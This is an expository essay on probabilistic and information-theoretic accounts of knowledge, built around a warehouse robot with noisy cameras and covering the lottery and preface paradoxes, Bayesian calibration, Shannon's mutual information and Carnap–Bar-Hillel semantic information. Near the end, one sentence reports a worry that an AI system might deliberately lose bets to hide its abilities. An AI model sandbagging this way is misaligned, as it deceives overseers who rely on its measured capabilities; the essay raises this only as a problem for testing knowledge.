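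The 90% camera writes 3 with probability 0.9 if the parcel is in bay 3 and with probability 1/70 if it is in bay 5, so a 3 multiplies the odds on bay 3 against bay 5 by 63. If the robot looks again and the camera independently writes another 3, the odds on bay 3 against each other bay rise to 3,969 to 1, and the robot's credence in bay 3 rises to about 0.998. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.95 and the parcel really is in bay 3, the robot does not know where the parcel is after one look but does after two. If a smear on the lens causes the errors, the second look adds much less evidence, because the smear is likely to cause the same error again.

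Everyday speech gives some support to a probability threshold for knowledge. The philosopher Henry Kyburg points out in *The Logic of Risky Knowledge* that people claim to know when the last plane to Los Angeles leaves, or that a table is 63.40 inches long, give or take 0.15. We count such claims as knowledge even though timetables and measurements are sometimes wrong.

Thresholds also help with a puzzle from Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne, which Rothschild and Spectre discuss. Someone lines up 1,000 fair coins and flips them in turn until one lands heads. We seem to know that they won't all land tails. It also seems that if a coin is fair, and for all we know someone will flip it, then for all we know it will land tails. Applied to each coin in turn, this principle implies that for all we know all 1,000 will land tails. With a threshold of 0.999, the principle fails at the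 tenth coin. The chance that the flipper reaches that coin is 1 in 512, too high to rule out, but the chance that the flipper reaches it and it lands tails is 1 in 1,024, low enough to rule out.

### A lottery with eight bays

Kyburg also devised the best-known problem for thresholds, first published in 1961. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* describes a version in which a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. If a probability above 0.99 makes a proposition rational to accept, it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket, and also that one of them will win.

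The parcel robot faces a small version of the lottery paradox every morning. Before it looks, each of the eight bays has a probability of 7/8, or 0.875, of not holding the parcel. With a threshold of 0.85, the robot accepts of every bay that the parcel is not there, though the parcel must be in one of them. If its route planner skips every bay that the robot accepts is empty, the robot will not visit any of them.

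A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) shows how small risks add up to this result. A sentence's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal but not exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Two premises with an uncertainty of 0.1 each therefore guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8, as in the case of the morning van. Eight premises with an uncertainty of 0.125 each guarantee no probability above zero, because their uncertainties sum to 1. In the parcel example, the conclusion "the parcel is in none of the bays" does have probability zero.

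Raising the threshold to 0.9 would avoid the paradox with eight bays but not with twenty, since each of the twenty would be empty with probability 0.95. For any threshold below 1, the paradox returns in a large enough warehouse. Fred Dretske required a probability of 1 for knowledge, but no noisy sensor can provide it.

Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents the paradox as a clash between three principles: that a highly probable proposition is rational to believe, that if two propositions are each rational to believe then so is their conjunction, and that an explicit contradiction is never rational to believe. Kyburg gave up the second principle. In his system, an agent can accept anything that follows from a single accepted statement, but it cannot always combine two accepted statements. The robot can accept that bay 1 is empty and that bay 2 is empty, but not that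 both are, since that has a probability of only 0.75. This avoids the contradiction, but a robot that plans routes has to combine facts all the time. Kyburg also required the evidence for a statement to meet a stricter threshold than the statement itself. He conceded that this leads to a regress, because that evidence needs its own evidence, which must meet a still stricter threshold.

The threshold account of knowledge also requires truth. That removes the contradiction, because one of the eight propositions is false and so can't be known, but it has another odd result. Suppose the parcel is in bay 3. The robot's credence that each of the other seven bays is empty passes the threshold, and all seven propositions are true, so on this account the robot knows them. If it can also know what follows from them, it can work out that the parcel is in bay 3 before switching on its camera. Anyone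 who wants to keep the threshold must deny, with Kyburg, that knowing each of several things is enough for knowing them all together.

### Mistakes in a book and in a log

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a writer who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes that the new one contains at least one mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admits that the writer would then have to change some of the beliefs to have a rational set, which may be an unwelcome implication.

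If the robot keeps a log of 100 independent readings and has a credence of 0.9 in each, it is in the writer's position. It should expect about ten mistakes, and the probability that there are none is about 1 in 38,000. We can avoid the lottery paradox by denying that anyone knows a ticket will lose, and few people would object. It is much harder to deny that a careful historian knows the things she says in her book.

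In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson disagrees with Kyburg and holds that people can extend their knowledge by competent deduction from many premises. If the historian knows each statement, she can know the conjunction, even if it was objectively improbable. For Williamson, knowledge depends on whether the belief is false in a close possible world, and many small risks of error need not mean that there is such a world. If this is right, a high probability is not even necessary for knowledge. But then someone could know something that looks like a terrible bet, which many people will find harder to accept than Kyburg's limit on conjunctions.

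### Evidence that is only statistical

If you hold one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery, it seems wrong to say that you know it has lost before you hear the result. After you read the winning number in a newspaper, you do seem to know, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in a million times. *How to mistake a trivial fact about probability for a substantive fact* notes that the statistical grounds for expecting one ticket to lose apply equally to every other ticket. But the newspaper report depends on which ticket won.

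Suppose a second robot has no camera, but its records show that 95% of parcels from today's supplier go to bay 3. Its credence that the parcel is in bay 3 is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the robot with the camera. But if the parcel is in bay 3, many people would be more willing to say that the robot with the camera knows it.

Martin Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016) argues that evidence justifies a belief when it would be abnormal, and so would need an explanation, for the belief to be false given that evidence. A low risk of error is not enough. A misprint in the newspaper needs an explanation, but a winning ticket does not, since some ticket had to win. Similarly, if the supplier's parcel turns up in bay 6, that needs no explanation because it is just one of the 5%. But the 90% camera is wrong one time in ten in normal operation, so its mistakes may not need an explanation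 either. Smith's account explains why statistics about suppliers do not give knowledge, but it may also imply that a single reading from a noisy sensor does not, even though noisy sensors were the reason for considering a threshold.

### Why consistent credences can be wrong about the world

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about bets. If a robot has a credence of 0.6 that the parcel is in bay 3 and 0.6 that it isn't, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the parcel is there, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it isn't. Buying both would mean spending $1.20 and getting back $1, wherever the parcel was. We can find this fault without looking in the bays, but correcting it won't tell us where the parcel is.

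Two coherent robots can assign different credences to every uncertain proposition about which bay the parcel is in. Suppose one considers all eight bays equally likely, and the other considers each bay twice as likely as the one before it. The first robot's credence in any such proposition is a multiple of 1/8, and the second's is a multiple of 1/255. Those numbers coincide only at 0 and 1, so the robots agree only on propositions that are impossible or certain.

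An agent can avoid choosing an arbitrary probability by using a range. Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, imagine a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a blue marble is anywhere from 0 to 0.7. Such ranges distinguish ignorance from a known even chance, but a range can be coherent and still false, as the range for blue could be if someone had miscounted the red marbles.

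Bayesians usually reply that evidence brings coherent agents' credences together. If the 90% camera independently writes 3 three times, the robot that began with a credence of 0.9999 in bay 5 will raise its credence in bay 3 to about 78%, and a fourth 3 will take it above 99%. But this works only if the robot is right about the camera. If the camera has jammed at 3 and the robot's model allows only for independent errors, a robot that began with equal credences will update correctly and still be more than 99.99% sure of bay 3 after three looks, wherever the parcel is. A designer could add jams to the model, but can't add faults that nobody has thought of.

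On one day in eight, the parcel will be in bay 3 anyway. On the threshold account, the robot then knows where the parcel is, because its credence is very high and the proposition is true. So the account fails the luck test, just as justified true belief does.

### Which of a machine's states are its credences?

Flint points to another gap, which would remain even if we solved the problems with thresholds. A designer can use probability theory to build a reasoner that stores and updates credences, but the theory doesn't help someone who finds a finished machine work out which of its states are credences. Flint compares the theory to the assembly manual for a particular computer, which is not a good definition of computation. Researchers might discover that a neural network approximately carries out Bayesian inference, but Flint expects this to take a lot of work, which they would have to repeat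 for each network.

Even the parcel robot is a less clear case than it looks, because the number 0.9 appears nowhere in the version that has only a register and steering. We might try to infer its credences from its behaviour, as Frank Ramsey proposed for people in the 1920s. Driving to bay 3 suggests that the robot considers bay 3 the most likely, but any credence above 1/8 could be the highest of the eight. Suppose it could also spend two minutes on a second look that always gives the right answer, and that a wrong trip wastes ten minutes. If it wants to save time and drives off without looking again, its credence in bay 3 must be at least 0.8. But a robot with a credence of 0.6 would do the same if it treated a wrong trip as wasting only four minutes.

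We can therefore infer an agent's credences from its choices only if we know what it wants, or if we see enough consistent choices to work out its credences and desires together. The simple robot makes too few kinds of choice for that, and a trained network's choices may not be consistent. A language model's credence could be, among other things, the probability it gives to the next word or the confidence it states when asked. These can differ, and the laws of probability do not determine which of them, if any, is the model's degree of belief.

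### Stable belief and probabilistic knowledge

Hannes Leitgeb's *The Stability of Belief* (2017) offers a way to keep a threshold and still let agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Leitgeb calls a proposition stable if its probability would stay above one half whatever the agent learned that was compatible with it. The strongest proposition that a rational agent believes must be stable, and the agent also believes everything that follows from it. When there are finitely many worlds, an uncertain proposition X is stable if and only if each world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together:

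$$P(w) > P(\text{not } X) \quad \text{for every world } w \text{ where } X \text{ is true}$$

The stability requirement handles the robot's lottery. Before the robot looks, "the parcel is not in bay 1" is not stable, because its probability would fall to one half if the robot learned that the parcel was in bay 1 or bay 2. The robot therefore believes only that the parcel is in one of the eight bays. When the 90% camera records 3, the probability of bay 3 rises to 0.9, more than the 0.1 for all the other bays together, so the robot can believe that the parcel is there.

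The log of readings causes more trouble for Leitgeb's theory. Suppose the robot reads the positions of six parcels, with independent errors. The probability that all six readings are right is about 0.53, so the robot can believe all of them. If it adds a seventh parcel, the probability that all the readings are right falls to 0.48, and it can no longer believe any of them. Leitgeb accepts that what it is rational to believe depends on which possibilities the agent is considering, so the robot could still believe the first reading when it considers that parcel alone. This seems tolerable for belief but much less so for knowledge, since adding a seventh parcel should not stop the robot knowing where the first one is. Leitgeb's theory is also about rational belief rather than knowledge, and a stable belief can be false, or true by luck.

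Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that credences can be knowledge. On this view, the robot may know that the parcel is probably in bay 3 without knowing that it is in bay 3. The content of this knowledge is a condition on probabilities rather than a set of possible worlds. Moss holds that probabilistic beliefs, like other beliefs, can be justified or unjustified and can suffer from Gettier-style luck. Suppose one robot has a credence of 0.9 because of a working camera, and another started with 0.9 for no reason. Moss's view lets us distinguish the two, which coherence alone does not.

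But on some mornings the 90% camera writes 3 when the parcel is in bay 5. If the robot still knows on those mornings that the parcel is probably in bay 3, it can know this and be wrong about where to drive. If it doesn't know this, some fact must distinguish those mornings from the ones when it does. That fact cannot be the physical chance, since the parcel is already in bay 5. Moss gives a good account of what an agent with a noisy sensor might know when it doesn't know where the parcel is, but we still need to say when it does know where the parcel is.

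### Credences without knowledge

A Bayesian can decline to ask whether a high enough probability is knowledge. Richard Jeffrey argued that we could describe people's opinions by their degrees of belief alone, without outright belief. An engineer who took this approach would ask whether the robot's credences are calibrated instead of whether it knows where the parcel is. Its credences are calibrated if about 90% of the propositions to which it gives a credence of 0.9 are true, and likewise for other credences.

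A robot that ignores its camera and gives every bay a credence of 1/8 each morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. The usual remedy is to score accuracy as well, for instance with the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the robot's credences and the truth, counting 1 for the right bay and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The robot that ignores its camera scores 0.875 every day, while one that updates correctly on the 90% camera averages about 0.19. If the engineer can identify the robot's credences, these scores are more useful for choosing between cameras than an argument about the word "knowledge".

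The approach still needs an account of evidence. When the robot updates, it gives "the register holds 3" a credence of 1. Something must explain why it should become certain of that and not of "the parcel is in bay 3". Williamson's explanation, that an agent's evidence is what it knows, is not available to someone who has given up knowledge. Jeffrey instead allowed evidence to be uncertain, and Nilsson gives a similar rule. If the robot is only 95% sure that its register holds 3, its credence in bay 3 should be a weighted average:

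$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{70} \approx 0.856$$

The calculation is straightforward, but the rule does not supply the 95%. A robot that got that figure from a faulty memory check would be as coherent as one that got it from a good check.

The Bayesian also gives up the distinction between being right and knowing in a particular case. Over many mornings, a robot that trusts a jammed camera will score much worse than one with a working camera. But on a single morning when both cameras write 3 and the parcel is in bay 3, the two robots get the same score if each has a credence of 0.9 in bay 3. Yet only the robot with the working camera would have gone to the right place if the parcel had been in bay 5.

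## What do Shannon's measures say about an agent, and what do they leave out?

A camera's register varies with the parcel's position unless the camera is jammed. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures how closely one thing varies with another. Using it requires no account of belief, and the result is the same however a machine encodes what it records. The theory therefore looks like a promising way to find out what a machine knows, especially when nobody can tell which of its states are beliefs.

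### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome when all we have is the probabilities. It had to change smoothly as the probabilities change and, for equally likely outcomes, to grow with their number. If we divide a choice into stages, the uncertainties of the stages, weighted by how often we reach each one, had to add up to the uncertainty of the whole. Shannon proved that only one formula does all this, apart from the choice of unit:

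$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here X is whatever we are uncertain about, p(x) is the probability that it has the value x, and the unit is the bit. Shannon called H the entropy because the same formula appears in statistical mechanics. If a parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight bays, the entropy is 3 bits, and it takes three yes-or-no questions to find the parcel if each question halves the remaining bays. The entropy is lower when some outcomes are more likely than others. One of Shannon's examples has four possibilities with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. If these were bays, a robot that always asked about the most likely remaining bay would also need 1.75 questions on average.

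The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once we know Y. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives what we now call the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Let X be the parcel's bay and Y the number in the register. The perfect camera leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 3 bits. With the 90% camera, we don't know whether a reading is right, and the entropy of a 90–10 chance is about 0.47 bits. If the reading is wrong, the parcel could be in any of seven other bays. That is a further 2.81 bits of uncertainty, but it arises only one time in ten, so it adds 0.28 bits on average:

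$$I(X;Y) \approx 3 - 0.47 - 0.28 = 2.25 \text{ bits}$$

A camera that is right 90% of the time doesn't necessarily carry 90% of the information, or 2.7 bits. Shannon made the same point about a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in 100 wrong. The line transmits about 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the noise made the received digits independent of the transmitted ones, half of them would still be right, but the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin. Similarly, a robot that picks a bay at random is right one day in eight and has no information about where the parcel is.

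The missing 0.75 bits also measure how much correction the robot needs. Suppose an observer who sees both the bays and the register sends the robot corrections. Shannon proved that, over a long run of parcels, the observer can correct all but a tiny fraction of the mistakes by sending 0.75 bits per parcel, but not by sending fewer.

Mutual information also gives a sensible result for the jammed camera. If the register holds 3 every day, it shares 0 bits with the parcel's position, even on the days when the parcel happens to be in bay 3. But the result depends on which mornings we average over, which is the reliabilists' generality problem again. If an otherwise perfect camera jams at 3 on one morning in 10,000, its mutual information is still about 2.999 bits over all mornings, including the morning of the jam.

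### Why Shannon left out meaning

Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer who designs a telegraph line doesn't know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message in some set. The design depends on how many messages there are and how probable each one is. The designer can save time by giving short codes to common symbols, as telegraphers did when they used a single dot for E. Shannon also proved that every noisy line has a capacity, a rate below which suitable coding can make errors as rare as we like and above which no coding can. The capacity does not depend on whether a telegram is true or what it is about.

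In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He added that the engineering aspects of communication might still be relevant to meaning.

Shannon's paper also contains a simple precursor of the language model. To imitate English, Shannon chose each word according to how often it follows the word before. One way to do this is to pick a word in a book, open the book at another page, read until the same word turns up, and write down the word that comes next. The resulting text included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought "not at all unreasonable". The method relies only on which words follow which, without any facts about writers or attacks. Developers now train language models to reduce the same kind of uncertainty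 about the next word, using far more of the preceding text.

### A register that is always wrong

Suppose a wiring fault makes the robot's register record the next bay along, so that it holds 4 when the parcel is in bay 3, and 1 when the parcel is in bay 8. Each number still corresponds to exactly one bay, so the mutual information is 3 bits, as before, even though every entry is false if we read it as a bay number.

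This fault would hardly matter to Shannon. If a line always turns the same signal into the same result, and never turns two different signals into the same result, the receiver can undo the distortion. There are 40,320 ways to pair eight numbers with eight bays, and all of them preserve all 3 bits, including the 14,833 in which the register never holds the right number.

Whether the shifted register is wrong depends on what its entries mean. If the steering program subtracts one from the entry, a 4 plausibly means that the parcel is in bay 3, and the robot is right every day. If the program instead drives to the bay whose number is in the register, the robot is wrong every day. The mutual information between the register and the bay is the same in both cases, so it fails the content test. It also fails the truth test, because an entry has to mean something before it can be true or false.

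A language model could have the same fault. Imagine a collection of documents that swaps Canberra and Ottawa whenever it mentions them as capitals. A model trained on this collection could predict similar documents as well as an ordinary model predicts ordinary ones. It would also carry as much information about the capitals as the ordinary model, since anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. But when users asked for the capital of Australia, it would output "Ottawa".

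Two sensors can also have the same mutual information with the parcel's position but differ in content. If one detects only whether the parcel is in bays 1 to 4, and another only whether the bay number is odd, each provides 1 bit, but a robot could learn different things from them. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the parcel's position carries as much information about the register as the register does about the position, yet we would not say that the parcel represents the robot's memory.

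### Can we recover the content of a single reading?

The 90% camera's 2.25 bits are an average over many mornings, so the figure is the same whether the camera writes 3 correctly or writes 3 when the parcel is in bay 5. In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2018) argues that Shannon's theory does contain a notion of content, which disappears only when we take the average.

Isaac traces this notion to Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. They developed much the same mathematics as Shannon but needed it for a different purpose, to work out what intercepted messages meant and how the Germans had set their Enigma machines. They therefore measured how strongly one piece of evidence supported one hypothesis. On Isaac's account, the content of an event e is a list with a number for every event eᵢ in the model:

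$$\log_2 \frac{P(e_i \mid e)}{P(e_i)}$$

The number is positive if e makes eᵢ more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. When the 90% camera writes 3, the entry for bay 3 is +2.85 and the entry for each other bay is −3.13. When it writes 5, bay 5 gets the +2.85 instead, so a 3 and a 5 have different contents. Both lists average 2.25 bits when each bay is weighted by its new probability, so the average doesn't show which bay the camera reported.

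This is an improvement because it distinguishes the sensor that detects odd numbers from the one that detects the first four bays, and it applies to a single reading. But on Isaac's account, a 4 in the shifted register has the same content as a 3 in a normal one, because both make it certain that the parcel is in bay 3. The shifted register is therefore always right, though it seemed always wrong. Isaac can accept this because the account is about natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, and not the conventional meaning of a numeral. But a robot that reads the 4 and drives to bay 4 has made a mistake, and the list for its register does not explain what the mistake was.

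The content test also requires a single proposition, and the list doesn't pick one out. Isaac notes that smoke means danger and low visibility as well as fire, and a 3 from the perfect camera makes several propositions more probable. We can shorten the list by including only events that matter to whoever receives the signal, but then the receiver's interests determine part of the content.

This account also has difficulty with error. Suppose damp grass smoulders and gives off smoke without any fire. For Isaac, the smoke means only that fire has become more probable, which is true, given how often smoke and fire go together. By the same reasoning, the 90% camera makes no error when it writes 3 and the parcel is in bay 5. Dretske, who also built on Shannon, required certainty for both information and knowledge. Isaac's approach handles noisy sensors better than Dretske's, but it doesn't let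 us say, as we ordinarily would, that the reading was wrong about the parcel.

Isaac does suggest one way a signal could misrepresent the world. Shannon's theory assumes that the probabilities are stable, and if they change, a signal's old list no longer matches them. The jammed camera fits this description. For years a reading of 3 made it certain that the parcel was in bay 3, but since this morning the reading has made no difference to the probabilities. The 3 would then misrepresent the probabilities even if the parcel were in bay 3, so Isaac's account could distinguish a lucky reading from a good one. We would still have to decide which period to take the probabilities from, and Isaac leaves the full analysis to future work.

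There is some experimental support for treating such lists as meanings. John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy listed, for each word in a large body of text, how much it raised or lowered the probability of finding other words nearby. They then compared the lists to answer synonym questions from an English test. Once Bullinaria and Levy replaced the negative numbers with zeros, the lists did better than every other method they tried, but without that change the lists did worst. Isaac blames small samples for the bad negative numbers. Even so, he emphasises that the lists contain what words convey about other words, which is not the same as what they convey about the world.

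Chloe Thompson, in a comment on the first post in Flint's series about knowledge, suggested measuring single cases with Kolmogorov complexity instead, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. By this measure, a map contains knowledge of an object's location if it makes the shortest program for that location much shorter. A dot put on the map at random would count as knowledge if it happened to be in the right place. Thompson saw that as an advantage, because we could assess an inscribed rock from space without knowing who or what had inscribed it. For the robot it is a disadvantage, because the jammed camera's 3 would count as knowledge whenever it happened to be right.

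### The casing, the microscope and the recorder

The failures so far concern content, truth and luck. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) found others that concern use. A computer inside the sealed shipping container might search for an object with its camera and store the object's location. An investigator could move the object and repeat the search many times, then calculate the mutual information between the object's position and the computer's physical state. The investigator would not have to know how the computer stored locations, or even that it was a computer. A single snapshot would not be enough, because mutual information depends on probabilities.

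But light from the object also falls on the computer's casing, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time, these traces could give the casing high mutual information with the object's position. If mutual information is knowledge, the casing may know as much about where the object is as the computer does.

Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that this depends on the prior, the probabilities we start with. His example is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. Let A be 1 if the parcel is in bays 5 to 8 and 0 if it isn't, let B be a fair coin toss, written as 1 or 0, and let C be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. C depends partly on where the parcel is, but we learn nothing about its location from C unless we know something about B. Other light and heat could hide the object's traces in the casing in the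 same way, so that only someone whose prior already specified this background could read them.

Varma is right that we can't say how much information the casing carries until we specify what else varied between trials. But background noise is rarely as random as a fair coin, so it would normally reduce the information without eliminating it. Varma also accepts that photographic film could count as accumulating knowledge for someone with the right prior, which is enough for the counterexample. If the robot's casing contained a film camera, an engineer could develop the film and see where the parcel was, but the robot would be no better at finding it.

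Another commenter, duck_master, accepted that even a rock has knowledge of human affairs if we describe it as a quantum object. If we describe it as an ordinary object, with only its larger cracks and rough chemistry, it has much less. This view is consistent, but it leaves open which description to use for a machine. Flint replied that information in a rock's quantum structure doesn't help us find out what an AI system can act on.

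Flint's second counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. It is plainly learning about itself. But nothing remains uncertain about X once we know X, so everything has complete information about itself:

$$I(X;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid X) = H(X)$$

The computer's mutual information with itself equals its entropy both before and after it draws the diagram. Flint takes that entropy to be constant. Even if it rose, perhaps because unpredictable data filled the memory, the increase would not measure self-knowledge, since a rock also has complete information about itself.

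We can repair this by comparing one part or aspect of the computer with the whole. Flint tried counting only what the machine stores at a digital level, where we can predict its next state without tracking its electrons. A programmer who knows all the ones and zeros in a computer's memory can predict the next ones and zeros, although each could correspond to countless arrangements of electrons. As the computer draws its diagram, these ones and zeros come to carry more information about its processor. The traces in the casing do not form such a level, so they no longer count.

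A machine that only records every image from its camera is a counterexample even to the repaired definition. Its memory is digital, and a single photograph can contain far more information about a warehouse than a register with eight possible values. If the machine replaced its photographs with a model of the warehouse, we would normally say it understood the warehouse better, but it would usually lose information, because processing data cannot add information about the data's source.

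In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint uses a go-kart to show a problem with measuring knowledge by mutual information. The go-kart records data from all its sensors on a hard drive, but it drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and carries on. This go-kart has more mutual information with the track than one that sees turns coming and plans for them. Flint therefore went on to consider defining knowledge by its effect on action.

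If we measure information about the parcel's bay instead of the whole warehouse, the recorder loses its advantage. When the photographs show clearly where the parcel is, they and the perfect camera's register each have 3 bits of information about its bay. The measure still does not reflect that the steering program can use the register but not the photographs.

One commenter on Flint's posts proposed keeping mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and building richer kinds on top of it. In this broad sense, an object knows about anything it shares information with. The commenter defined know-how as the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. Information counts as accessible, relative to a goal, if it makes an object better at achieving that goal. By this definition, the robot's register would contain accessible information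 about the parcel, but the casing's traces would not.

This may be a good order in which to develop a theory, but adopting it means giving up the claim that mutual information is enough, because only the later layers distinguish the register from the casing. Flint replied that we would also need to define a goal in physical terms. We can read the parcel robot's goal in its manual, but a trained system may have no manual, or may pursue a goal other than the one its manual describes.

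### Is information necessary for knowledge?

Flint concludes that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. The shifted register, the casing and the recorder are good evidence that it is not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary looks strong for the parcel robot, at least on an ordinary day. If the register has no mutual information with the bay, the parcel's location makes no difference to what the register contains or how its contents vary, so a correct entry is a coincidence.

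But suppose a contract guarantees that the parcel is always in bay 3. The entropy of its position is then zero, so nothing can carry information about it. Yet a robot with a perfect camera can look into bay 3 and, it seems, come to know that the parcel is there. To maintain that knowledge requires information, we would have to include possibilities in which someone breaks the contract. That seems reasonable, but we have to choose the possibilities and their probabilities before we can apply Shannon's formulas.

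No such adjustment works for truths of logic and mathematics, because there are no possibilities in which they are false. Shannon's example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. Its output involves no chance, so its entropy is zero, and the digits need not be sent to someone who can build a second machine to calculate them. If that is impractical, Shannon allows us to ignore what we know about the source and treat the digits as random. Each digit then counts as about 3.32 bits. This is sensible for choosing a telegraph line, but at each position it gives nine impossible digits the same probability as the correct one.

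In the discussion of Flint's first post, duck_master gives the example of multiplying 384,384 by 20,201. He did not know the product when he woke up, then learned from a calculator that it is 7,764,941,184. The product always had zero entropy, so his brain could not have gained mutual information with it. A test for mathematical knowledge therefore cannot require mutual information with the truth that the agent knows. The calculator's display carries information about which keys he pressed, and perhaps about whether the calculator works, but not about the product. For abstract truths, duck_master proposes testing whether an agent gives the right answer when asked, or would bet on it at high odds. Flint's worry about deception applies to bets as well as to answers, since a system might deliberately lose bets to hide its abilities.

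## Can information be measured by what a sentence rules out?

A sensor that detects the first four bays and one that detects odd-numbered bays have the same mutual information with the parcel's position, because Shannon's measures depend only on probabilities. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and Bar-Hillel started instead from sentences whose meanings are already fixed, and measured the information in each sentence by the possibilities it rules out.

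### A census of three people

The theory applies to a small formal language with a limited number of names and basic properties. Its sentences combine these with words such as "not", "and" and "or", but cannot express measurable quantities such as length. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's main example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old.

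A state description is a sentence that settles all of these questions, for example by describing a as a young man, b as a young woman and c as an old woman. There are six yes-or-no questions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 state descriptions, which serve as the possible worlds of the theory. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is true in four of them, because it leaves c's sex and age open. Its content is the set of the other 60, which it rules out. (Strictly, the content is the set of denials of those 60.)

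Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that one sentence's information include another's if and only if the first logically implies the second. Defining a sentence's content as the state descriptions it rules out meets this requirement. For example, the sentence about a and b rules out 60 state descriptions. It implies "a is male", which rules out 32 of those 60.

To measure how much information a sentence carries, we also need its logical probability, p(s). This is the probability it has before any evidence, and it depends on the structure of the language, not on how often things happen. The simplest choice is to give each state description the same probability, here 1/64. The two measures are then:

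$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s) \qquad\qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

The sentence about a and b has a probability of 4/64, so its cont is 15/16 and its inf is 4 bits.

### Why there are two measures

The basic properties have to be logically independent, and "in bay 3" and "in bay 5" are not, since a parcel can't be in both. But three independent properties are enough to identify the bay: being in bays 1 to 4, being in an odd-numbered bay, and being in bay 1, 2, 5 or 6. Bay 3, for example, is the only one with the first two properties and not the third. The three properties give eight equally probable state descriptions, one for each bay. "The parcel is in bay 3" rules out seven of them, so its cont is 7/8 and its inf is 3 bits. "The parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4" has a cont of 1/2 and an inf of 1 bit.

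Suppose the robot learns first that the parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4, and then that it is in an odd-numbered bay. The first fact does not change the probability of the second. Each has a cont of 1/2 by itself, but the second adds only 1/4 to the total because the first has already ruled out bays 6 and 8. A third independent fact would add only 1/8. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found it implausible that a sentence should carry less information merely because an unrelated one came first. By the inf measure, each of the three facts adds 1 bit.

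However, inf conflicts with another natural idea, that two sentences together never carry more information than the sum of their separate amounts. "The parcel is in bay 1, 2, 3 or 4" and "the parcel is in bay 3, 5, 6 or 7" carry 1 bit each, but together they place the parcel in bay 3, which is 3 bits. With cont, the combined amount never exceeds the sum. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that our intuitions about amounts of information are inconsistent, and that we need at least two measures to capture them.

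### A measure for a single statement

This theory can distinguish the two sensors. We can express a positive reading from one as "the parcel is in one of bays 1 to 4" and a positive reading from the other as "the parcel is in an odd-numbered bay". Each reading carries 1 bit, but they rule out different bays and so have different contents.

If the language also describes the register, the theory can distinguish a fact about the parcel from a fact about the robot's memory. "The parcel is in bay 3" and "the register holds 3" rule out different state descriptions, because state descriptions cover every logically possible case, including those that could not occur with a perfect camera. The theory therefore passes the content test for any state that we have already translated into a sentence.

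Carnap and Bar-Hillel also used averages. The expected inf of an observation has the same form as Shannon's entropy, with logical probabilities in place of frequencies. In one of their examples, Jones has a 1/4 chance of being bright, 1/2 of being average and 1/4 of being dull, so we could expect 1.5 bits from measuring his intelligence directly. He takes a test instead. A high or low score would reduce the expected 1.5 bits to 1, but a middling score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Since half of all results are middling, the test provides only 0.25 bits on average, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it a poor test.

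But scoring the sentence alone leaves out the camera's reliability. "The parcel is in bay 3" carries 3 bits whether the robot got it from a perfect camera, the 90% camera or a jammed one. Shannon's measure gives the jammed camera 0 bits, which seems a better description of what the robot can learn from it.

We can bring reliability back in by replacing p(s) in the formula for inf with the probability of s given the evidence. After the 90% camera writes 3, "the parcel is in bay 3" would add only 0.15 bits, while "the parcel is in bay 5" would add 6.13 bits. But someone who knows how the camera behaves has to supply those probabilities.

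### "Too informative to be true"

Suppose a worker opens the bays one at a time and reports each one that is empty. Each report adds 1/8 to the total cont. The first report adds 0.19 bits to the total inf, the second adds 0.22, and the amounts keep growing until the seventh adds 1 bit. Only one bay is then left, and the total inf is 3 bits. If the worker reports that this bay is empty too, the reports rule out every state description, so the total cont reaches 1 and the total inf becomes infinite.

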